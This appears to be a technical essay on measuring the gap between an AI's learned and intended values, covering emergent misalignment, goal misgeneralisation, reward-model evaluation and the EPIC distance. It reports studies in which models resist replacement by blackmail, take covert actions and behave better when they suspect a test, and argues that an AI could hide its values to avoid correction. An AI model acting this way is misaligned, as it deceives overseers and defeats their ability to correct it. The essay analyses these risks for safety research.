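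Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. Those two each had over 200 billion weights, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. They trained eight models on 13 datasets and scored each model from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible change. The scores ranged from 0.565 for a 14-billion-weight model to 0.001 for one with 27 billion, while matched controls stayed near zero. The different training data may explain the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice. Domingues and colleagues warn that the top score may partly reflect lost ability, and that LoRA may have had little effect on the lowest-scoring model because of its unusual architecture.

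Some of the original findings also look fragile. When Nadaf repeated the security-course control on Qwen2.5-14B, the models trained on "educational" insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for those trained on plain insecure code. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of good advice realigned a misaligned model and seemed to keep it from becoming misaligned again. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again.

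The damage also spreads unevenly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 test questions were to the harmful training data in the original model's internal representations. The further a question was from the data, the less harmful the model's answers tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment. Developers might therefore learn more about where a model will go wrong by comparing the situations it faces with its training data than by measuring how far its weights have moved.

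### Regions where safe behaviour persists

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes to the weights of four open models and tested whether they still refused harmful requests. The models stayed about as safe as before up to a certain distance, and beyond it their safety collapsed almost at once. The researchers called the safe region a *safety basin*. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines it as the set of bounded moves along random directions that keep a model's rate of harmful compliance below a chosen threshold.

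Yet training on ten harmful examples took Llama-2-7B out of its basin and raised its compliance rate on 520 harmful requests from 0.2 to 85.2 per cent. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, the rate stayed at 0.2 per cent.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) find that the effect of changing a model's weights depends heavily on the direction of the change. They estimate with 99 per cent confidence that, for changes of one fixed size, more than 90 per cent of directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged. They also searched for the most damaging direction at that size, and even a short move along it destroyed the model's abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Moving the weights in the direction set by ten steps of harmful fine-tuning quickly destroyed safety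 but preserved mathematical and coding ability.

Geometry explains much of this. Suppose a single direction in weight space controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random move typically shifts the weights along that direction by only about 1/84,000 of the move's length, because the rest of the move is in directions that don't affect refusal. Training, by contrast, moves the weights in directions that change the behaviour it rewards, so a basin mapped with random changes is weak evidence that an error produced by training is harmless.

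The basins also cover only one kind of safety. Rao and colleagues tested their emergently misaligned models on a benchmark of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment, because the models mostly went wrong on innocent questions. A model could therefore be well inside its basin, as Peng and colleagues measure it, and still respond to an innocent question by advising the user to rob a bank.

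### Leaving one thing out of a description

People who say an AI's values are "almost right" are often comparing descriptions. They imagine a list of what humans care about and an AI that has learned nearly everything on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile" that leaving out a single part of human values could make the future worthless. For example, a mind with almost all human values but no sense of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. He claimed that more than one omission would be this disastrous, but not that every omission would.

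His argument holds only if the missing item has no weight at all in the AI's values and nothing else in those values has the same effect. A mind without boredom might still seek variety if it loved learning. The argument also depends on the AI being powerful enough to push the world to an extreme, since a weaker one would leave much of the variety in place whether or not it valued variety.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove a theorem of this kind in "Consequences of Misaligned AI". In their model, people's utility depends continuously on several attributes of the world and rises with each, but limited resources force tradeoffs among them. The AI's reward depends on only some of these attributes and rises with each of those. An AI that keeps increasing its reward takes resources away from the omitted attributes, because it can always use those resources to raise a rewarded one.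 If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

This ruins the outcome only under a further assumption. Roughly, there must be a limit to how much gains in one attribute can make up for losses in another, and the ignored attributes must be able to fall far enough for that limit to matter.

The same omission from a learned reward can cause very different losses, depending on the intended reward. Suppose an AI divides the time of ten nurses between two wards, and its learned reward counts only staffing in the first, so it sends all ten there. If the intended reward is the total number of nurses at work, people lose nothing. If the intended reward is the sum of the square roots of the two staffing levels, an even split scores 4.47 and the AI's choice scores 3.16, a loss of 29 per cent. If it is the sum of their logarithms, the score falls without limit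 as staffing in the second ward approaches zero.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, replied to Yudkowsky in "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (2022). She thinks deleting a component is a poor model of the errors to expect from AIs trained on large amounts of data, and that the effect of a deletion tells us little about the effects of smaller changes. She notes that a face looks badly wrong without a nose, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave noses out. She adds that people's values differ, and that even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how they reflected, so human values occupy a region rather than a point, and a slightly misaligned AI might fall inside it.

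Grace's argument holds only if learning errors are small everywhere that matters, including in situations unlike the training data. Noses appear in nearly every photograph of a face, but some human values seldom show up in ordinary data. The booking assistant that didn't know what to do when a child was ill had this kind of gap. Emergent misalignment is also evidence against her argument, because narrow training caused errors that were neither small nor confined to the training topic. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers usually chose bad data deliberately.

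### From distance to stake

For reward functions, we can work out exactly what a small distance guarantees. If the L2 distance between R_H and R_A is ε, no single step's reward differs by more than ε. With a discount factor of γ, the two returns of any policy then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Since no policy beats the corrected one under R_H, it follows that

stake ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

The same limit applies to the human loss, so a small L2 distance guarantees a small stake, but only in the reward's own arbitrary units. If the two rewards are 0.01R and −0.01R, an AI choosing once between the two steps has a stake of only 0.01, but that is the AI's entire range. The limit also loosens over long tasks. With γ = 0.99 it is 200ε, so the distance must be below 1/20,000 of the AI's range to guarantee a stake below 1 per cent of that range.

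This result supports Grace's view if the error is small for every outcome the AI can bring about. It doesn't apply to the nurses under the logarithmic reward, because there the error keeps growing as the second ward empties.

Distance between weights gives a much weaker guarantee. The stake is how much the network's return under R_A falls when correction changes its weights. It can't exceed the distance between the old and new weights multiplied by the return's steepest slope on the straight line between them. The return may be nearly flat in random directions, but developers choose a correction because it changes behaviour, so the slope in that direction may well be steep. Chen and colleagues prove that in a suitably smoothed model, the size of the basin limits how much any fine-tuning can lower a benchmark score. To use this result to bound the stake, developers would need a benchmark that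 scores outcomes as R_A does, so they would already have to know R_A.

How easily a model can be retrained does not measure how far its values are from the intended ones. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 good examples to restore a model trained on insecure code. This shows that the repair was easy for the developers, but not whether the model had any values to lose.

When an AI's values omit something, its stake in the error is how much it would lose, by its own values, if the missing item were put back. An AI that counts only the first ward loses half its reward if correction moves five of the ten nurses to the second. But if a tenth of one nurse's time would keep the second ward's patients alive, the AI loses only 1 per cent, even though those patients would die without the correction. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom might be in a similar position. If it rates a thousand different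 experiences almost as highly as the best one, it would lose little by switching between them. So human values can be fragile in his sense even when the AI has little reason to defend its error.

An extra item can have the opposite effect. Suppose the AI values both wards correctly but also values immaculate record-keeping, which the developers don't care about at all. From the AI's point of view, the intended reward is missing an item, so the theorem applies with the roles reversed. A corrected AI would take every nurse off record-keeping, and if the learned reward includes the logarithm of the time spent on records, the stake has no upper limit. Yet someone comparing the two lists of values would count only one difference, as they would for the AI that forgot a ward.

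## Disagreement in behaviour

Developers rarely know what a network's weights mean, but they can watch what it does. The simplest behavioural measure is *choice agreement*, the share of decisions on which two agents pick the same action. The booking assistant that missed one exception agreed with the intended policy on 249 of 250 days, while the two that overvalued punctuality did not agree with it on any day.

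*Preference accuracy* applies the same idea to a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons to score an AI's answers. Researchers hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that this measure requires only people's preferences, not the true reward, and that it treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Misranking two nearly identical answers therefore counts as much as preferring dangerous advice to good advice.

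Agents that act partly at random need a comparison of probabilities. *Total variation distance* adds up the differences between two distributions p and q and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. *KL divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio between them:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

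If one assistant books the early train 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, the total variation distance between them is 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.037 in one direction and 0.044 in the other, and it is infinite if the first assistant ever does something the second never does. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), links the two measures, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

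In what Gleave and colleagues call the *rollout method*, researchers train a new policy on the learned reward and score it by the intended one. The human loss is the gap between that score and the best possible score. A poor score may only mean that training failed to find a good policy for the learned reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) adds that the score depends on the training algorithm and on chance events in the environment. To measure the stake, researchers would have to train a policy on the intended reward and score it by the learned one. This is possible with a reward model, which outputs a score for any answer, but researchers have no such scorer for an AI's own values.

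### Same choices, different values

Suppose the agent in Gleave and colleagues' example, which shares its user's favourite state but swaps the other two, has the following values.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Learned value | 10 | 0 | 9 |

While A is available, choice agreement is 100 per cent, the total variation distance and the KL divergence are both 0, and the rollout method gives a perfect score. When A is unavailable and the agent chooses C, the human loss and the stake both rise from 0 to 9, the largest loss possible with the remaining options.

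An agent that thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of losing access to A has an expected stake of 0.09, less than 1 per cent of its range. It might have no reason to resist correction today but a strong reason on the day A closes. Developers who measured agreement before that day would have no warning.

A preference test might reveal errors in an agent's values that its behaviour doesn't show, because the test can include options the agent never takes. For example, if the agent's values rank A correctly against B and C but rank B and C in the wrong order, their accuracy across the three pairs is 67 per cent. But if the test always presents the best option alongside several worse ones and checks only whether the best scores highest, the accuracy is 100 per cent.

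Hidden differences between reward functions can affect behaviour even when the agent's options stay the same. Gleave and colleagues also compare two reward functions on a small grid with a cliff. Both have the same best route if every step lands where the agent intends, but if the agent often slips, the best policy under one of them takes a detour, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4.

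### Different choices, nothing at stake

Two agents can also disagree constantly when correcting one to match the other would lose nothing by either's values. Suppose one courier always takes the north road and another always takes the south road. Both roads take 20 minutes, and the couriers care only about delivery times. Turning one courier into the other would not change any delivery time, yet their choice agreement is 0, their total variation distance is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite.

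Gleave and colleagues give an extreme case in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. Every policy then earns the same return, so regret is zero under any reward. No distance between rewards can therefore guarantee a minimum loss in every environment.

A language model can phrase an answer of a few hundred words in an enormous number of ways, so two equally helpful models may almost never produce the same text. A large distance between their outputs could reflect a dangerous difference in values or only a tendency to write shorter sentences.

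### What agreement guarantees

Agreement does limit the stake if we measure it over whole *trajectories*, meaning complete sequences of states and actions from now until the end of the task. Let P_A(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ if the AI keeps its present policy, P_H(τ) its probability under the corrected policy, and g(τ) its total discounted reward by the AI's values. Then

stake = Σ [P_A(τ) − P_H(τ)] g(τ)

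Wherever the two distributions overlap, the terms cancel. What remains is an amount of probability equal to the total variation distance, which correction moves from some trajectories to others. At worst, it moves all of it from the best trajectory to the worst, so

stake ≤ (g_max − g_min) × TV(P_A, P_H)

The first factor is the AI's range, measured between single trajectories rather than between the average returns of policies. The two ranges are the same if nothing is left to chance, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose the AI's actions matter only in an emergency, which arises 1 per cent of the time, and make a difference of 100 points when it does. Swapping the best policy for the worst then loses 1 point on average, and the total variation distance between the two policies is 0.01. Multiplying that distance by the 1-point range between policies would give a limit of 0.01, which is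 less than the true loss. Multiplying it by the 100-point range between trajectories gives the correct limit of 1.

This bound is attractive because it holds for every reward function. If developers knew that the AI would behave almost the same in future as the corrected AI, they could conclude, without knowing anything about its values, that its stake was a small share of its range.

However, two policies that agree on almost every single decision can still behave very differently over a long trajectory. If they differ with probability at most ε at each step, the total variation distance between their trajectories over T steps can be as high as 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With 99 per cent agreement per step, that is 0.63 over 100 steps and almost 1 over 1,000. KL divergence also accumulates, since the divergence for a whole trajectory is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. By Pinsker's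 inequality, a total KL divergence of 0.02 keeps the total variation distance to at most 0.1, but the inequality gives no useful bound once the total reaches 2.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The assistant that missed one exception always departs from the intended policy at some point in the year, so its total variation distance over the year is 1 and the bound permits any stake up to the full range. Its actual stake was 0.4 per cent. We could tighten the bound by comparing only the features of a trajectory that the AI cares about. For the couriers, we would compare only delivery times, and the distance would fall from 1 to 0. But this requires knowing what the AI cares about, which the original bound does not.

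The trajectories must also be the ones that would occur if the AI acted freely. If developers observe 3,000 complete test runs and find no disagreement, they can be 95 per cent confident that the two policies disagree in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs, provided that the runs they care about come from the same distribution as the tests. If real use has a 5 per cent chance of leading to situations the tests did not cover, developers cannot conclude from the tests alone that the stake is below 5 per cent of the range. That chance may not be fixed, because an AI that values something the tests never offered may seek it out.

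### Goals that come apart in new situations

Experiments on *goal misgeneralisation* show how widely an AI's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour when it acts freely. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, even though its training rewarded the right one.

The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game about dodging obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. If the agent values reaching the end, it would lose nothing on the training levels by being corrected to value the coin. But taking the coin finishes the level, so when the coin is elsewhere, a corrected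 agent would never reach the end, and the original agent would lose everything it values.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the error. Developers may therefore need few extra examples if they can correctly guess which features of training might mislead an AI. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether colour or shape should matter. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

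The CoinRun agent also shows how hard it can be to say what an AI's learned reward is. It had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials where it got that far. The critic's estimates suggest that the agent's goal was to be at the wall, while the actor's behaviour suggests that the goal was to go right.

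An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce this kind of failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

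Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, most of them on one goal and then a second. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, with 100 attempts per pair. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects, although they had never had to choose between two goals during training.

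Those preferences depended on an agent's whole training history. An agent retrained on a second goal still tended to value features of the first, even when they were irrelevant to the second. If correction works similarly, a corrected AI could agree with its developers throughout the new training and still pursue its old goal elsewhere. However, these agents were small networks in simple mazes, and they generalised differently from Langosco and colleagues' agent. Their preferences usually depended more on shape than on colour.

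### Accuracy before training and results after it

Reward models allow a more direct check, because researchers can measure a reward model's accuracy and then see how well a policy trained on it performs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, with similarly accurate reward models producing policies of varying quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with results after training.

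*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The team also tested 113 reward models on *best-of-N* selection, in which a fixed language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores predicted performance on this task well, with a correlation of 0.87.

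Benchmark scores predicted much less when researchers used 17 reward models to train a policy than when they used reward models for best-of-N selection. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about 60. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts, and some of the top-scoring reward models barely helped. The scores probably predict training results less well because best-of-N selection only chooses among answers the language model already gives, while training can push the policy towards answers unlike any in the benchmark.

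How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of policies trained with it also depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in results, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60 per cent. This suggests that a test can be informative when it resembles the later use, although 17 models is a small sample.

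Two reward models with almost equal accuracy can also have opposite effects on the policies trained with them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two reward models that explain their reasoning before choosing an answer. The models scored 87.9 and 88.5 per cent on RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two more benchmarks. The researchers used each to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

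Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' reasons. For example, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic reply uses bullet points. A policy trained by that judge could learn to produce bullet points without sympathy. On RewardBench 2, 36.7 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, compared with 20.1 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Gemini-3-Pro supplied the reference reasons and judged whether the other models' reasons matched them, so these percentages may partly measure similarity to Gemini, whose own rate was 1.7 per cent. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a related failure, in which a small reward model seemed to raise a policy's scores mainly by making its answers longer.

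Shang and colleagues explain why the number of errors in a reward model is a poor guide to their effect on training. In a simplified setting with a single prompt, they prove that errors barely affect training if they are confined to answers the starting policy almost never gives. Training on the flawed reward then produces a policy close, in total variation distance, to the one produced by training on the true reward. But the longer training runs, the rarer those answers have to be for the guarantee to hold.

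Other errors help. A mediocre answer that is common at the start of training can become increasingly likely and delay progress towards a better one, so a reward model that wrongly scores it low can speed up training. Shang and colleagues used these findings to weight errors by the harm they do. The weighted accuracy usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

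An error that has no effect in one training run may still matter later. The agent that preferred C to B had made such an error, which was harmless as long as the agent never had to choose between them.

### When an AI suspects a test

A language model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently for that reason. In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked models to sort them. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

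A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, where it discovered that an executive planned to replace it and found material it could use to blackmail him. In one version, they asked it to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. Total variation distance is at least the gap in probability for any one event, so the distance between the model's behaviour in the two groups was at least 0.486. But the researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so some other difference between the runs might explain part of the gap.

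In "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and the team found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent and its absence made them more frequent. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

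The models may have learned to be cautious in tests, so none of this proves that they were protecting their values. But an AI that wanted to protect its values would have the most reason to behave well in tests when it had the most to lose from correction. Among AIs that can recognise a test, those with a lot to lose could therefore agree with their developers in tests as often as those with nothing to lose.

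## The EPIC distance between reward functions

Behavioural tests give little evidence about situations they don't create. Researchers who have both reward functions can instead compare the rewards directly, including rewards for steps that neither policy takes. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) measures the difference as a distance from 0 to 1. It first removes differences that cannot affect which policies are best, then measures how closely the remaining rewards correlate. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small enough EPIC distance limits both the human loss and the stake.

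### Changes that leave the best policies alone

*Potential shaping*, like scaling every reward by the same positive number, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′. Almost all of these additions cancel over time. The step into a state adds γ times its potential. The step out subtracts the full potential, but it comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to the same amount. In an endless task, only the potential of the starting state remains, and every policy loses exactly that.

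Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a shop and chooses its next location at each step. The intended reward is 4 for going from the depot to the shop and 0 for anything else, and γ is 0.5. Giving the depot a potential of 2 and the shop a potential of 0 changes the rewards as follows.

| Step | Intended reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | −1 |
| Depot to shop | 4 | 2 |
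| Shop to depot | 0 | 1 |
| Shop to shop | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the intended reward, the shaped reward gives the robot less for a delivery and more for coming back, and it penalises waiting at the depot. If the robot starts at the depot, this lowers its return from 5.33 to 3.33 for shuttling back and forth forever, from 0 to −2 for waiting at the depot forever, and from 4 to 2 for delivering once and staying at the shop. Every policy's return falls by 2, so shuttling is still the best.

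Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which all states have the same potential. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in "Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (1999) that potential shaping never changes which policies are best, and that any other addition will, for some reward and some environment, make all the original best policies suboptimal. Gleave and colleagues therefore treat two rewards as equivalent if scaling and potential shaping can turn one into the other.

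Shaping and scaling a reward function don't affect how much an AI has to lose from correction, relative to its range. This stake is a difference between two returns, and shaping lowers both by the same amount. Scaling multiplies the stake and the range equally. A distance can therefore ignore both changes without losing information about the stake as a share of the range.

### Removing the shaping

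EPIC removes shaping by *canonicalisation*, which replaces each reward function with a standard representative of all its shaped versions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The lowercase letters describe the step being evaluated, and the capital letters are random variables. S and S′ are independent draws from the same distribution over states, and A is a draw from a distribution over actions. The formula adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts γ times the overall average reward.

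Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both the reward for the step and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. Raising the potential of s′ by 1 raises the reward for the step by γ and lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by 1. The formula adds γ times that average, so these changes cancel too. The averages also include the potentials of the random states. Subtracting γ times the overall average removes these, because S and S′ have the same distribution.

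The intended reward for the robot's step from depot to shop is 4. If both places are equally likely, the average reward is 0 for leaving the shop, 2 for leaving the depot and 1 overall. The canonical reward is therefore 4 + 0 − 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The shaped reward for the same step is 2 and all three averages are 0.5, so the canonical reward is again 2 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.5.

Now suppose the robot learned the right reward for deliveries but also learned a reward of 2 for each step it stays at the shop. The canonical rewards differ as follows.

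| Step | Intended reward | Learned reward | Canonical intended | Canonical learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.75 |
| Depot to shop | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Shop to shop | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

The L2 distance from the intended reward is 2 for the learned reward and 2.45 for the intended reward's harmless shaped version, so the learned reward wrongly appears closer. Canonicalisation corrects this because the intended reward and its shaped version have the same canonical rewards.

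### Correlation and coverage

EPIC then compares the canonical rewards by their *Pearson distance*,

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every reward changes nothing. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and a reward and its exact negative 1. The square root makes small distances demanding: a distance of 0.01 requires a correlation of 0.9998.

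The correlation is an average over steps, weighted by a chosen probability distribution called the *coverage distribution*. Gleave and colleagues recommend one that broadly covers all plausible steps. In large environments, they estimate the distance using steps sampled from a policy, such as one that acts at random.

For the robot, with equal weight on all four steps, the correlation is 0.75 and the EPIC distance is 0.36. If nobody corrects the robot, it makes one delivery and then stays at the shop forever. If somebody corrects it, it keeps shuttling. The robot's own return is 6 without correction and 5.33 with it, so it has 0.67 at stake, or 11 per cent of the range under its own reward. The human loss is 1.33, or 25 per cent of the range under the intended reward.

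### The bound on both losses

Gleave and colleagues' main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that each policy is the best possible under its own reward. Applied to an AI facing correction, it gives

stake ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖₂ × D_EPIC(R_A, R_H) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of the AI's rewards, computed as the square root of their average square over the coverage distribution. It has the same units as those rewards, while the EPIC distance has no units. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for losses that add up over time, and multiplies the bound by 100 when γ is 0.99.

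K must be large enough that, at every moment, the probability of either policy taking any given step is at most K times that step's probability under the coverage distribution. For example, if a policy is certain to take a step whose probability under the coverage distribution is one in a thousand, K must be at least 1,000. If either policy might take a step that has zero probability under the coverage distribution, no K is large enough and the theorem guarantees nothing.

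The 16 is the product of factors of 2, 2 and 4 in the proof. The proof first canonicalises both rewards and scales them to the same length. For either policy, the returns under these two rewards then differ by at most K/(1 − γ) times the average gap between the rewards, and that gap is at most twice the EPIC distance. Comparing two policies doubles this bound. Converting back to the original units multiplies it by the length of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R_A‖₂.

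Gleave and colleagues point out that the theorem works under either reward. Swapping the rewards gives a bound on the human loss, with only ‖R_A‖₂ replaced by ‖R_H‖₂, since the distance is the same in both directions and K already covers both policies. A small enough EPIC distance therefore limits the stake, which a small human loss alone does not.

But the distance doesn't indicate which loss is larger. In one of the earlier drug examples, the AI stood to lose 0.01 and people stood to lose 1, and in the other these losses were reversed. With equal weight on the three outcomes, the EPIC distance is 0.50 in both.

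The bound is also very loose. For the robot, K is 4 and ‖R_A‖₂ is 2.24, so the theorem limits the stake to about 102, although the robot's whole range is only 6. To guarantee a stake below 1 per cent of that range, the EPIC distance would have to be below about 0.0002.

The bound is looser in larger environments. A grid of 100 cells with four possible moves has 40,000 combinations of start, action and destination, and with equal weight on all of them K could be as high as 40,000. If each move from a given cell can lead to only one destination, researchers can restrict coverage to the 400 possible steps, which cuts K to 400. Even then, with γ = 0.99, the bound is 640,000 times the typical reward times the EPIC distance. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that both losses shrink to zero as the distance does, if everything else stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues prove a similar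 result for continuous environments in which rewards change smoothly, though later work on STARC showed that EPIC lacks certain worst-case guarantees.

### How well the distance predicts results

Gleave and colleagues first computed EPIC exactly on a three-by-three grid. Two of the reward functions, Sparse and Dense, look different, but their distance is 0 because one is a scaled and shaped version of the other. Another two, Path and Cliff, have the same best route unless the agent is likely to slip. Their distance is 0.27, even though the best policy for either one loses nothing under the other if the agent never slips.

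A simpler method correlates the total returns of whole episodes without canonicalising the rewards. On a task in which a point moves along a line, it placed two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart, because shaping subtracts the potential of the starting position from each episode's return, and that position varied. EPIC correctly placed them less than 0.001 apart. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons on this task in 17 seconds, whereas training policies on the rewards would have taken over four hours.

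A harder test used PointMaze, in which the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned four reward functions from data generated with the true reward. One came from regression on the true reward and another from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The other two came from versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations while training a policy to imitate them.

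To see how much the coverage distribution mattered, they computed each distance using steps from a random policy, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward and scored them by the true reward. Returns closer to zero are better. The table also includes Mirage, a reward they designed to fool the distance.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
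|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

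The distances ranked the four learned rewards in the same order under all three kinds of coverage. The two rewards with small distances produced policies about as good as those trained on the true reward, while the two AIRL rewards produced poor ones. This was also true in a new maze with the wall moved, where a policy from the original maze would run straight into the wall. The distances came only from the original maze, yet they also predicted the results in the new one.

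The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. These rewards were apparently reasonable for the steps those policies took but misleading for other steps, including those taken by a new policy trained from scratch.

The returns also depend on how well training works. In the new maze, policies trained on the comparison reward did better than policies trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward did not find the best possible policy. Because the experiment used so few rewards, its results support the broad distinction between small and large distances better than any finer ranking.

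Every return in the table uses the true reward, so the experiment tests how well the distance predicts the human loss but not how well it predicts the stake.

### Mirage and rarely visited states

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than it gives at the goal. The spot is far from the agent's starting position, on the other side of the wall. A random policy seldom reaches it, and an expert on its way to the goal is even less likely to reach it.

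Under random coverage, Mirage was therefore only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any of the learned rewards. Under expert coverage, its measured distance was no larger than the sampling error when comparing the true reward with itself. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. Mixed coverage raised the distance to 0.397, because the mixture followed the expert's route around the wall and then wandered off it.

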